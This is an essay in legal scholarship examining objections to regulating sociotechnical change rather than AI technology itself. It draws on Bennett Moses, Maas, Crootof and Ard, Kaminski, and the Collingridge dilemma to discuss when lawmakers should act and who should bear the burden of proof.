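# Objections to regulating sociotechnical change instead of AI technology

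## What it means to regulate sociotechnical change

Some legal scholars think lawmakers should look first at sociotechnical change, meaning changes in what people can do, what they actually do and how they relate to one another once a technology is in use. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW Sydney, has argued for a general version of this view since the 2000s. Matthijs Maas, who writes on the global governance of AI, applies a related version to AI. Governments often start with the technology instead. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an "AI system" and attaches duties and prohibitions to certain systems that fit the definition.

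The thesis is that sociotechnical change, rather than the arrival of a technology such as AI, should prompt and shape regulation. The three main objections are that it is too vague to tell a legislature when to act, that it makes the law act too late to prevent catastrophic or irreversible harm, and that it conflicts with setting rules in advance for the most capable AI models. Few critics have directed these objections at Bennett Moses or Maas by name, and most of the material comes from wider debates about regulating technology.

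### The terms

"Technology" has too many meanings for one definition to cover, so Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, uses the meaning that matters most to lawyers. It comes from Donald Schön, who in 1967 defined technology as any tool, technique, product, process or method "by which human capability is extended". *Structuring Techlaw*, by Crootof and Ard, starts from the same definition, and both papers exclude law and other social systems of control from it.

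Sociotechnical change is change in what people can do, what they do or how they relate to one another, brought about by a technology and its social use together. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, a textbook on technology regulation, points out that trains let production spread across a continent and forced communities to keep a common time. Before that, Buffalo at one point had three railway times and Pittsburgh six. A complete technical description of a locomotive would include none of this, so the technology alone is a poor guide to such change. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, similarly writes in passing that what unsettles law is "really, the social use of technology".

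A regulatory trigger is the condition that gives lawmakers a reason to act. A regulatory target is the thing a rule applies to, which may be an artifact, an actor or an activity. The trigger and the target can differ. When the United States Congress passed a railway safety statute in 1893, the trigger was the danger that rail operations posed to people, but the targets were brakes and couplers.

### Bennett Moses's argument

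Bennett Moses starts from the premise that technology limits what people can do, while law restricts which of those things they are allowed to do. Nobody needed a rule about vehicles on fixed tracks before such vehicles existed. She finds that four kinds of legal problem can follow when a new kind of conduct becomes possible, and shows them arising from two technologies with little else in common, railways and in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

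- A need for new rules. Railways endangered workers and local communities, and IVF raised health and social worries that led to calls for a ban or for regulation.
- Uncertainty about how old rules apply. Lawyers did not know whether an embryo outside the body was a person, property or something else. In 1834 an English court held that a covenant to use a railway for a toll created no property right; in 1842 another found one in a covenant to build a railway across someone's land.
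- Rules that cover too much or too little. In most jurisdictions no criminal penalty applied to "stealing" an embryo. Carriers, meanwhile, had a duty to deliver goods to the recipient's own premises, which a railway could not practically do.
- Obsolescence, where the premise behind a rule has gone. The law presumed that a right to cross another's land was personal unless its holder owned property nearby. That made little sense when the holder was a railway company.

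Most new technology causes none of these problems. The electric can opener needed no new law, and traffic rules still applied to cars with electric windows. A Massachusetts court had little difficulty deciding whether a name typed at the end of an email was a signature, drawing on earlier cases about telegrams. Novelty is therefore a weak sign that the law needs to change, and lawyers who consider only the technology will see legal crises that don't exist.

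Calling for the regulation of sociotechnical change is different from calling for technology-neutral rules. Technology-neutral rules apply whatever technology people use, while the scope of technology-specific rules depends on a named or defined technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) argues that neutral drafting may treat today's technologies fairly but cannot guarantee that a statute will keep doing so as technology changes. She puts more trust in institutions that can revise the law, including courts, agencies and law reform bodies.

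Her 2013 article, subtitled *Problems with "Technology" as a Regulatory Target*, applied the argument to what regulators should target. In a passage that Leenes quotes from her 2017 chapter, she asks lawyers to stop thinking about "regulating technology" and to think instead about "adjusting law and regulation for sociotechnical change". The changes she lists are in the things people create, the activities that are "possible and performed", and the networks of people and technology that form around them.

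That list is wider than her earlier one. In *Recurring Dilemmas* Bennett Moses counted only what had become practically possible, and set aside shifts in custom and the slow economic effects of many small inventions. By 2017 she also counted what people actually do. The wider list covers more changes but is harder to define, and a lawmaker who waits until people do something new will act later than one who responds when it becomes possible.

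### A ban on manipulation, if an AI system does it

She likes to use Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act as an example against technology-specific rules. She discussed it at a 2025 forum in Sydney, transcribed in Croucher, Bennett and colleagues (2026), *Panel Session 1*. The provision applies only if someone places on the market, puts into service or uses an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, someone must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

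If the words "AI system" were deleted from Article 5(1)(a), the ban would cover the use of such techniques by any means. The requirements about manipulation, distorted choice and harm would stay the same. Two websites might use the same deceptive screens to push visitors into the same ruinous purchase. One uses a machine-learning model to choose which screen to show, while the other shows them in a sequence that a programmer fixed by hand. Under the Act, an AI system is one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The hand-coded site doesn't do this, so Article 5(1)(a) covers only the first site, although visitors to both lose the same amount of money. The deletion would extend the ban to both. Bennett Moses told the forum that she could see nothing in the provision that the deletion would make worse.

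She may be drawing that conclusion too quickly. The shortened ban would also reach salespeople, advertisers and political campaigns, and courts would have to decide where hard persuasion ends and manipulation begins. EU consumer law also already forbids many manipulative practices by traders, so the gap is smaller than Article 5 alone suggests. But neither point explains why the law should treat systems that use inference differently from hand-written code. A better defence of the AI-only wording is that machine learning makes manipulation cheaper and more precise. UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), a submission to the Australian government from researchers at her university, accepts that it does. That is a good reason for a legislature to address manipulation now, but a much weaker reason to leave other methods out of the ban.

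The submission argues more generally that defining a technology and regulating it works only where the problem lines up with the technology, as it did with human reproductive cloning. It reviews the harms in the government's discussion paper on AI and finds none that matches that paper's definition of AI. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly claimed welfare debts from large numbers of people, ran on explicit programming. Organisations also used statistics and stereotypes to discriminate before they had machine learning.

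### A definition that moved

Any difficulty in defining a technology is also a difficulty for rules specific to it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published one definition of AI in 2019 and a substantially different one in 2023. The newer definition centers on inference, which the older one did not mention. Bennett Moses observed at the same forum that public hope and hype about AI continued throughout, and she doubts that inference is what worries people.

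This is decent evidence that a statute built on the current definition may become outdated. It is weaker evidence that there is nothing stable to regulate, since drafters sometimes change a definition because they have found a better way to describe the same thing.

Bennett Moses's alternative is to "start with the values", which she illustrated with hiring. Australian discrimination statutes typically prohibit employers from deciding "on the grounds of" sex or race. Their drafters had a prejudiced human in mind. A hiring system trained on past data can disadvantage women through proxies without ever receiving sex as an input, and an employer who deletes the sex variable to avoid direct discrimination may make the result worse. Computer scientists have offered more than thirty definitions of fairness, which cannot all be met at once, and the statutes contain no guidance on choosing among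 them. She would therefore have legislators decide which practices they want to stop and which tests employers should run, whether a person, a system or a mix of the two makes the decision. In her fourfold scheme, the discrimination statutes are an example of old rules with the wrong scope. She explains that legislatures seldom take this approach because a politician gets more credit for announcing a law on AI than for clarifying several discrimination acts.

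### Maas's four layers

Maas is also suspicious of the word "technology", which he names as the most misused word in technology law in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, a mock interview on his newsletter, criticalmaas. His book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), describes three kinds of change that governance has to cope with: changes in AI's uses and impacts, changes that AI causes in international law, and political changes among the institutions that govern AI.

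Maas's main addition is to divide AI into four layers, according to Rayón-Viña (2026) in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*. The bottom layer is techniques, meaning algorithms and methods. These produce capabilities, which are functions that can complement or replace human performance. Applications put those capabilities to use in a particular domain. The top layer is impacts, which are changes in behaviour, social relations and power.

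In the hiring case, the technique is a model that learns from past records, and the capability is ranking people. The application is a firm's use of the ranking to choose whom to interview, and the impact is a change in who gets work and in what rejected applicants can find out about the reasons. The same technique could rank films with no comparable impact, so a rule written for the bottom layer, the technique, tends to cover too much. It may also cover too little, because a firm can have the same impact using a different technique. The scheme by itself leaves a regulator free to aim a rule at any of the four layers.

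### Replacing technology-centred rules, or adding to them

On a strong reading of the thesis, sociotechnical change replaces technology as the object of regulation. On a weak reading, regulating sociotechnical change complements approaches that centre on the technology. An objection that defeats the strong reading may not apply to the weak one.

Rayón-Viña reads Maas's book in something close to the strong sense. In her account, regulation now addresses the transformation in social organisation that the technology enables, rather than the line of code. Judging by its abstract, however, the weak reading is the right one for Maas's earlier chapter, *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021). The abstract describes existing approaches as "important" but "often siloed", with some focused on individual AI applications and others on AI's effects on existing fields of law. It recommends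 that policy actors "complement these approaches" with attention to how, when and why AI applications enable sociotechnical change. Regulators should consider "not just the technology", which still includes the technology among the things to consider. A critic who attributes the strong reading to Maas therefore needs to show that the later book abandoned the weak one.

Bennett Moses's position is harder to classify. Her 2017 framing sounds strong because she tells lawyers to replace one question with another. But in 2007 she accepted that banning a particular technology may sometimes be appropriate. The two positions are consistent if she insists on which question lawmakers start with but accepts that the resulting rule can take different forms.

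### Three jobs for one idea

Part of the difficulty is that the thesis uses one idea to determine when lawmakers should act, what they should target, and what kind of problem they face. Maas's chapter covers all three, under the headings of a rationale for regulation, its targets and a set of "problem logics". Someone can accept the idea for one of these purposes and reject it for another. For example, the railway statute of 1893 was passed because of a change in people's lives, but it regulated brakes.

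The objection from advance rules for frontier models is about what regulation should target. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Duties to test such a model before release apply to the model itself, before most of its uses exist. These duties are much harder to reconcile with the strong reading than with the weak one.

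The objection that regulating sociotechnical change means acting too late depends on what triggers regulation, which Bennett Moses's phrase "possible and performed" leaves ambiguous. If lawmakers must wait until people are doing the new thing, harm may occur before they act. They could act earlier if the new thing only had to be possible, but they would have less evidence.

Rayón-Viña criticizes Maas directly with a more practical objection to diagnosis, doubting that many public administrations have the analytical skill or coordination across sectors that Maas's framework requires.

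Vagueness is also a problem for the trigger, and a more serious one than for diagnosis. A vague concept can still help an official ask good questions about a known problem, but a trigger has to separate the cases that call for law from those that do not, and nearly every widely used AI product changes what somebody can do. Leenes, who accepts the thesis, concedes that telling people to look at the context of use does not tell them what to look for.

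## Whether sociotechnical change is too vague to trigger action

Nobody appears to have published this objection against Bennett Moses or Maas by name. The closest is Leenes's concession that "context of use" does not specify what a regulator should look for. A self-driving car's brand, colour and number of wheels don't matter to a regulator, but its lack of a driver in the traditional sense perhaps does. The phrase "sociotechnical change" gives the regulator no way to identify that feature.

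A critic could turn this difficulty into an argument:

1. A regulatory trigger has to tell officials when to act.
2. Social change is continuous, so there is no obvious moment at which it becomes large enough.
3. It has many causes, so officials cannot easily tell how much of it a technology brought about.
4. People judge it by values on which they disagree.
5. So sociotechnical change cannot tell officials when to act.

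Premise 1 is too strong if it demands a sharp line. Liability for negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, which nobody has ever defined precisely. Crootof and Ard recount that American courts adopted this test after the Industrial Revolution, when machines were injuring so many people that the older rule, which required victims to prove only causation, threatened to overwhelm the courts. They have applied it ever since. But a court applies the test to a particular accident that it must decide one way or the other, while a legislature has thousands of possible subjects and needs a trigger that lets it leave most of them alone.

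Sociotechnical change does badly on that measure more because it is broad than because it is vague. "Changes what somebody can do" is fairly clear, but it covers nearly everything, including electric can openers. A vague term can still separate cases, as "tall" separates most basketball players from most jockeys.

The gradualness of sociotechnical change is less of a problem than it looks, at least for existing laws, because it is much easier to tell that a law has failed than to say when it failed. The US Stored Communications Act let investigators obtain unread emails more than 180 days old with an administrative subpoena, but required a warrant for newer ones. This may have made sense when people downloaded their messages and deleted them from the server. Storage then became cheap, people stopped deleting things, and a growing share of their correspondence lost the protection of a warrant.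 The rule did not fail on any particular day, but by 2010 a federal appeals court had held it unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government read emails without a warrant.

The premise about causes matters for only some legal responses. If people need protection from a new kind of intrusion, for example, a legislature can provide it without working out how much of the intrusion the technology caused. But then lawmakers are responding to a problem, and "sociotechnical" adds little. Crootof and Ard seem untroubled by this, since they suggest lawyers could use their framework for legal uncertainty from any source.

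Premise 4 is true, although it is true of every proposal for a law. Some critics of facial recognition want it to be equally accurate for every group. Others think it gives too much power to whoever runs it, however accurate it is. The two groups could agree on every fact about what has changed and still disagree about what to do. A defender of the thesis can accept this, but should then say that change prompts lawmakers to investigate, and that a judgment about values has to come before any rule. Leenes's model for regulators works roughly this way, with separate stages for assessing the change, defining the problem, finding gaps in existing law and justifying regulation.

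What remains of the objection is a demand for a filter, and there have been at least four attempts that could supply one.

### Problem logics and legal disruption

Maas sorts AI issues into six "problem logics", which Rayón-Viña lists as ethical challenges, security threats, risks to physical safety, structural changes, common benefits and disruption of governance. An official works out which logic dominates in a case and chooses legal instruments to suit. For example, a delivery drone that might fall on someone raises a safety problem, and technical standards may be enough. If someone might fit the same drone with explosives, it raises a security problem, which standards for the manufacturer will do little about.

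The list is useful for diagnosis but filters out very little. It is hard to think of an AI product that fits none of the six logics, especially since one of them concerns benefits. Maas may not intend the list to filter more. In the abstract of *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change*, he connects the logics with how to approach AI applications as targets, a question that comes after whether they justify new regulation at all. Rayón-Viña ties the logics more closely to the case for intervening.

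Hin-Yan Liu, Maas and four co-authors propose a much stricter test in a 2020 article on AI and "legal disruption". As Crootof and Ard quote it, a development is legally disruptive only if it can fundamentally displace core legal presumptions, subvert legal principles or systematically distort the way a legal system functions. This excludes the can opener and probably also the email rule, since the legal system was functioning well enough to fix that rule. Words like "fundamentally" and "core" are vague too, but they leave fewer cases open to argument.

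The 2020 article's test for disruption need not also be a test for legislating. Maas's later book seems to give disruption a smaller role, since Rayón-Viña lists it as one of six kinds of problem. Crootof and Ard think the disruption threshold is unnecessary because any technology can create legal uncertainty as people's uses of it change.

### The scene that lawmakers had in mind

Kaminski takes the idea of an "imagined regulatory scene" from the law professors Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. People who make or apply a legal principle have a typical situation in mind, and the principle makes sense for that situation. A technology can upset the balance in the situation while the words of the law stay the same.

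Before about 1890, American law had no privacy torts, and people could mostly manage without them. Drawing someone from memory took time and skill, there was little market for the result, and neighbours could shun a gossip. After easy-to-use cameras and scandal newspapers arrived, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that people needed new law to keep the protection they had previously enjoyed without it. Drones have since upset the balance that developed around ordinary cameras. The operator may be too far away to shame, a fence doesn't block the view, and drones are cheap enough to make surveillance pervasive.

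So an official has something definite to look for, a practical barrier that lawmakers relied on and that a technology has removed. Harry Surden, whose work Kaminski discusses, makes this more concrete by looking at costs, which can at least be measured. Searching paper court records for personal information once took so much work that hardly anyone could do it on a large scale. He suggests that lawmakers consider a legal barrier when a practical one like this disappears.

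Kaminski acknowledges that people may have different scenes in mind and so disagree about which balance to restore. She also notes that the approach is arguably conservative, because it assumes that the earlier balance was a good one and may prevent social norms from adapting. In her view, a change in the scene opens an argument that could end in more law or less, and she does not offer the approach as a rule for when to legislate.

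### Crootof and Ard's three steps

*Structuring Techlaw* narrows the question further, from social change to doubt about the law. Its method has three steps:

1. Identify the kind of legal uncertainty that the technology has produced.
2. Choose deliberately between a permissive approach, which presumes against new rules, and a precautionary approach, which presumes in favour of restriction.
3. Choose a response, which may be to extend existing law by analogy, create new law or reassess the whole regulatory regime.

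The first step distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty, and Crootof and Ard illustrate all three with an autonomous vehicle on a highway.

**Application uncertainty** is doubt about whether or how existing law applies. Legislators wrote speed limits for human drivers, so someone has to decide whether the limits apply to a driverless car. Sometimes it isn't clear that any law applies. For instance, US federal gun control covers the sale and transfer of guns because few people used to have the money or expertise to make one, which left a gap that home 3D printing exposed. In other cases, several laws overlap and may conflict.

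The same invention can look like an overlap between existing rules or a gap in them. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example in which one body of law covers houses and another covers boats, and somebody invents the houseboat. Lawyers who call this an overlap strengthen the case for clarifying existing rules, while those who call it a gap strengthen the case for new ones.

**Normative uncertainty** is doubt about whether the law still serves its aims. If speed limits exist because people react too slowly at high speed, they may needlessly restrict a car that reacts faster, but they remain just as relevant if their purpose is to reduce pollution or save fuel. A law can also cover too little, and arguments about its scope may lead people to reconsider its purpose.

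This kind of doubt can remain after lawyers have settled how a law applies. One group of experts decided that civilian data does not count as an "object" that armies may not attack, because nobody can see or touch it. On that reading, the rule protects a local bank branch but not the bank's account data. The interpretation is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of protecting civilians.

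**Institutional uncertainty** is doubt about who should decide. A court could extend speed limits to autonomous vehicles, but it has no general power to make law. A legislature has that power but lacks an agency's expertise. The federal road safety agency has expertise in road safety, though not necessarily in robotics. Settling one kind of doubt can create another, as when a court reads a rule broadly to close a gap and makes it too restrictive.

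Crootof and Ard explain in a footnote that their subject is the relationship between technology and regulation, "not between technology and society more broadly". This narrower subject makes a better trigger because doubt about the law leaves evidence, such as lawsuits and conflicts between agencies, that people can notice without a theory of social change. For example, different American regulators have classed cryptocurrency as a currency, a security and a commodity, and each classification carries different obligations.

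The narrowing leaves Crootof and Ard weaker on one of Bennett Moses's four legal problems. They cover uncertainty, bad scope and obsolescence well, but are weaker on the need for new rules, which arises when a new activity causes harm that no existing law aims to prevent. They can reach some of these cases by treating a whole body of law as too narrow, as Warren and Brandeis did with tort law. But their approach offers little help when the law is clear and works as its makers intended, yet people are still worse off.

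Uncertainty does not always justify legislation. Crootof and Ard accept that some uncertainty is common with new technology, and that a gap in the law can do good by leaving room for innovation. Whether to close the gap is a normative question, so the answer again depends on values that people disagree about.

### An easy case and a hard one

Hiring software is an easy case because it fits so badly with Australian statutes written for prejudiced humans. Croucher, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Law*, record Bennett Moses's explanation of why the obvious alternative, indirect discrimination, is also a poor fit. Indirect discrimination occurs when a condition that applies to everyone disadvantages one group, and passing the software's screening could be such a condition. But almost any screening system will affect groups differently on some measure, so this test would catch nearly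 all of them.

Kaminski's approach identifies the problem immediately, because the prejudiced manager is no longer involved. Crootof and Ard's first step explains it more fully. It is unclear what "on the grounds of" means for a system whose grounds nobody can identify. The law may also defeat its own purpose, because it encourages employers to delete the sex variable. Courts cannot simply replace the law's wording with something better.

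Annabelle Bennett, a retired judge on the same panel, gave an example of that last constraint from the Court of Arbitration for Sport. A wrestler reached an Olympic final but then weighed in 100 grams over the 50-kilogram limit. Bennett drafted a decision in the wrestler's favour overnight, but abandoned it in the morning because the rule was too clear.

The other two attempts add less. Maas's list would correctly class biased hiring as an ethical challenge, but that is little help. Biased hiring software probably falls below the legal disruption threshold because discrimination law still works against prejudiced managers, although a lawyer could argue that decisions without identifiable grounds displace a core presumption. If the software does fall below the threshold, the threshold is too high to serve as a trigger. The case is easy mainly because the statutes already exist and most people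 accept their purpose.

A slump in white-collar hiring would be a much harder case. Suppose the United States had far fewer white-collar jobs than its past trend would predict because employers had stopped filling junior posts, not because of layoffs. Suppose also that AI was only one possible cause.

Higher interest rates could produce a similar gap, as could firms correcting for overhiring a few years earlier. The size of the gap would also depend on how long the old trend would have continued. The gap wouldn't be sociotechnical change in the relevant sense if AI had little to do with it.

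An official using Maas's list could classify the missing jobs as structural changes, but only after deciding that AI was responsible. The missing jobs clearly don't meet the legal disruption threshold. Crootof and Ard's first step reveals little, because nobody doubts that an employer may leave a post unfilled. Kaminski's approach reveals more, because American law on job loss is generally written for people who had a job. Large employers must usually give notice of mass layoffs, and unemployment insurance usually depends on past earnings, so neither helps a graduate whom nobody hires.

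That would be equally true if interest rates were to blame. A legislature could extend unemployment benefits to new graduates without knowing why they can't find work. But it would need to know before taxing automation or restricting the replacement of junior staff with AI, because those measures would do little for the graduates if AI weren't the cause. So the premise about causes is strongest against measures aimed at the technology, which are the ones supporters of the thesis already distrust.

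Regulators could also reasonably require less evidence for less burdensome steps. A large, unexplained shortfall would be a good reason to collect data on which firms use AI and whom they hire, even if it would be a poor reason for a tax. Maas's abstract lists "regulatory triage" among the uses of his approach. One way to triage would be to set a lower bar for investigating than for imposing duties.

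### Who would do the work

Somebody still has to investigate, and Rayón-Viña doubts that many administrations could, especially where specialist staff are scarce and political pressure is high. Maas partly answers this by saying that governance experts and "epistemic communities" (networks of people with recognised expertise on a policy question) can help. Rayón-Viña replies that Maas does not explain in detail how administrations would build these capabilities, or who would fund and oversee the work.

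This is a good objection to a government adopting the whole framework at once. It is a weaker argument for regulating the technology instead, because testing AI models also requires scarce specialists. It is also weaker against Crootof and Ard, because judges, agencies and practising lawyers routinely deal with application uncertainty.

Her other criticism is that Maas says relatively little about who gains and who loses from each reform. She directs this at his account of how AI disrupts governance, not at sociotechnical change as such, but it also applies to triggers. Leenes observes that industry typically complains either that the rules constrain it unduly or that they are unclear. Google urged the US Congress in 2016 to create a single national framework for self-driving cars, and Leenes thinks that companies making such requests want rules that favour them. If legal uncertainty is the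 trigger, firms with good lawyers can set it off whenever it suits them, while people who would have applied for jobs that no longer exist are much less likely to hire a lawyer.

Bennett Moses admits that her approach is "more work and less reward" for politicians. After clarifying discrimination law, they would have to start again on accountability and each of the public's other worries about AI. This makes them less likely to adopt her approach but doesn't show that it is wrong.

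Laws made quickly can also be hard to fix. Rosalind Croucher, who chaired the panel, recalled Australian laws from the mid-1980s that protected sperm donors by conclusively presuming that they were not the fathers. Legislators had overlooked the children's interest in knowing their biological origins, and much later had to amend the laws. This example only partly supports Bennett Moses, because the legislators did start with a problem, the donors' anonymity, and solved it. But they considered only one group's problem, and someone who starts with values can make the same mistake.

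### The reply that "AI" is vague too

Supporters of the thesis can answer that "AI" is no clearer, given how its official definitions have changed, though this does not make sociotechnical change more precise. A legislature can also define a vague technology in a statute, as the EU did with AI, and courts can apply that definition even if the line it draws is somewhat arbitrary. But the legislature could not usefully define how much social change obliges it to act.

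But a precise line is of little use in the wrong place, as the 180-day email rule shows. The US Audio Home Recording Act excluded recordings on a hard drive because its drafters did not expect people to listen to music on computers. As a result, the Act did not cover MP3 players, and it had no practical effect less than six years after Congress passed it.

The reply is strongest against critics who would have legislatures act in response to the arrival of AI. AI has already arrived, and its arrival identifies neither a problem nor a time to respond, so these critics cannot fairly object that sociotechnical change is too vague. The reply does not work against critics who would have legislatures respond to measured harm, because deaths, injuries and financial losses are usually easier to count than changes in how people relate to one another. However, legislatures that wait to measure harm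 cannot act until some of it has happened.

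## Whether the approach acts too late for catastrophic or irreversible harm

Lawmakers who wait for sociotechnical change to become visible may act only after the damage is done, as may those who wait for measurable harm. Critics of wait-and-see regulation have raised this objection for decades, but apparently nobody has published it against Bennett Moses or Maas in particular. Rayón-Viña criticises Maas directly but doesn't say his approach acts too late. She writes that the window for regulating AI "is not infinite" and presents this as part of Maas's own case for better frameworks.

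The objection has three premises: lawmakers who use sociotechnical change as their trigger have no reason to act until the change is visible, making law then takes time, and some harms, such as the loss of a species or a large number of deaths, cannot be undone by any later law. If all three are true, the approach fails for those harms, even if it works for others.

Lawmaking is slow whatever prompts it. American agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) argues that this process requires more evidence, earlier, than agencies can easily gather about a new risk. A legislature that responded to the arrival of a technology would face similar delays, although it would start sooner. The objection therefore depends mainly on the premise about visibility.

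### The Collingridge dilemma and the window of opportunity

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. People can still change a technology's course while it is new, but they know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the passage in full.

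Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer, explains both halves of the dilemma in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A technology's effects depend on what people make with it and how others adjust, so much of the evidence appears only after the technology has spread. By then, the people and firms that rely on it will resist restrictions. This is a problem for the proposal to regulate sociotechnical change, because that change takes the longest to observe.

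The law professor Gaia Bernstein calls the early period a "window of opportunity", a term she applied to privacy in *When New Technologies Are Still New* (2006). Crootof and Ard draw on her work to argue that a late rule may be better informed but less effective, or even impossible, once designs have settled and users have invested in them. For example, many home appliances, voting machines and satellites are open to hacking because nobody required better security at the start, and their owners are now unwilling to pay for an overhaul.

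Regulators can also lose their chance to act because opponents of regulation gain strength. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* cites fracking and e-cigarettes as cases where no powerful coalition opposed regulation at first, but one does now. Autonomous vehicles may face the opposite danger, since one widely reported crash could turn the public against them and end the chance of a safe transition.

Parson thinks the starkest version of the dilemma is wrong, because industrial democracies did clean up their cars, even though they began only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. He adds that late control counts as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay and nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. The history of pollution control is therefore a good answer to the claim that late law always fails, but not to an objection about irreversible harm.

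### Who has to prove what

The second step of Crootof and Ard's method is to choose between a permissive and a precautionary approach, which determines who bears the burden of proof. Under the permissive approach, lawmakers make no new rules until someone shows that specific harms are likely and serious enough, so the burden falls on the people the technology may hurt. This approach is the usual default, partly because lawmakers could not examine every small innovation. Under the precautionary approach, the burden falls on whoever wants to sell or use the technology. Lawmakers might impose a ban, a moratorium or a safety standard that the technology must meet first. An American drug company, for instance, must produce evidence that a new drug is safe before marketing it.

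Precautionary approaches vary widely in strength. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. The strongest version would ban a technology until its safety was firmly established. Some people would prefer cost-benefit analysis to either a precautionary or a permissive presumption, but Crootof and Ard point out that lawmakers still have to decide what to allow during the analysis. If they allow everything until it is finished, they have chosen the permissive approach.

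The choice matters because wrongly restricting a safe product is easier to correct than wrongly permitting a harmful one. The maker of a safe product loses money when it is restricted, and so has a strong reason to pay for studies showing that it is safe. The harm from a dangerous product may be spread across millions of people, few of whom lose enough to organise, while its makers have profits to defend.

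Leaded petrol is a clear example. Experts recognised its risks to public health as early as the 1920s, but industry lobbyists delayed regulation for over 50 years, partly by obscuring the data. Robert Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings came to determine an incorrect threshold for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe" problem as a few experts dominating a field.

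The law on leaded petrol came disastrously late because critics had to prove their case while the industry carried on selling. A late trigger was not the cause, since anyone looking for foreseeable harm had grounds to act in the 1920s. The thesis doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof, so a legislature could adopt Bennett Moses's trigger and still repeat that mistake. It would have a better chance of avoiding the mistake if it combined her trigger with a precautionary approach.

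The history of weather modification shows the risk of acting on every alarming forecast. In the late 1960s and 1970s, international lawyers expected powerful weather-control technologies soon, and some proposed entirely new legal regimes for them. Crootof and Ard report that the technologies never materialised, so building the regimes would have wasted political effort. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because cloud seeding did exist and states agreed a treaty in 1977 against hostile uses of environmental modification. But nobody gained the control over the weather that the larger proposals assumed.

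Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria in food, suggests that caution can also cause deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration took a precautionary approach to it, which may have allowed fatal bacterial infections that irradiation could have prevented. The people who would have benefited could not easily complain, since hardly anyone who dies of food poisoning can know that irradiation would have prevented it. So a mistaken restriction is easier to correct only when someone with money and a clear interest wants it lifted.

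### A break-even calculation

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let C be the avoidable cost of a badly fitted early rule, meaning the cost that lawmakers would save by waiting until they could write a better one. Let q be the chance that delay permits an irreversible loss, and L the size of that loss in the same units as C. Waiting is better only if

C > qL.

Suppose C is 10 and L is 5,000. The break-even value of q is then 10 divided by 5,000, or 0.2%. If q is 0.1%, the expected loss from waiting is 5, so waiting is better. If q is 1%, the expected loss is 50, so even a clumsy early rule is worth having.

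Only losses that the early rule would have prevented count towards q. Suppose the chance of disaster during the delay is 0.3%, but the rule would prevent only half of such disasters. Then q is 0.15%, the expected loss is 7.5, and waiting is still better. People who argue for early action based only on the size of a danger often leave out this step.

The estimates this calculation needs are hard to make. Parson describes a dispute about whether new particle accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. A few experts thought the risk deserved serious assessment, while others thought it remote or impossible. Analogies with better-known processes could provide only very weak upper limits on its probability. With the hypothetical numbers above, someone who put q at one in a million would wait, while someone who put it at 1% would not, and neither would have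 a record of similar disasters to consult.

If the possible loss is the end of civilisation, it is hard to justify setting L at 5,000 rather than 5 billion. With a large enough L, almost any q above zero justifies almost any restriction, even when the only evidence that a technology is dangerous is a frightening story. C may also include deaths, as food irradiation suggests, and those are irreversible too. A legislature can use the calculation to find which estimate people disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

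### Acting before the change is visible

Defenders of the thesis can reject the premise about visibility. Sociotechnical change includes change in what people can do, so lawmakers could respond to a capability that is clearly coming before anyone uses it. Maas appears to accept something like this, since the abstract of *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* lists better timing among the benefits of his approach. He has also written about foreseeable change with Jeroen Hopster, who works on the ethics of disruptive technologies at Utrecht University. They argue that the spread of existing AI techniques would bring further change even if AI made no more progress, a scenario they consider implausible.

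This reply brings back the forecasting problem. Lawmakers who act on foreseeable change have to foresee it correctly, and the weather-modification lawyers did not. People can also be right that a technology will cause harm but wrong about which harm. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains feared that passengers would suffocate at over 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers.

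Parson's comparison of past cases helps distinguish better forecasts from worse ones. A new technology can cause harm in familiar ways, since "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulators can therefore predict many effects of a new factory process from its input materials and waste. Their predictions are much worse when the causal mechanism is new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone. They also predict badly when the harm depends on how people respond. If parents could choose genetic enhancements for their children, for example, competition between families might matter more than any biological effect.

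On this evidence, foresight is weakest for the social changes that most interest Bennett Moses and Maas. But a legislature does not need to predict how a whole society will change to prevent a particular disaster. Boiler explosions were a familiar danger before passenger railways opened, because stationary steam engines had already killed people. An official who asked how a train might kill its passengers could have identified that danger without foreseeing commuting or standard time.

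Gene-editing kits are a harder case. When Parson wrote, hobbyists could buy a kit with limited capabilities for about $200. It was already clear that some organisms are dangerous and that more people might soon be able to make them, even though nobody could predict what thousands of amateurs would do with better kits. Parson thought society had only two broad options, to intervene earlier in research and innovation or to assume that everything would be fine.

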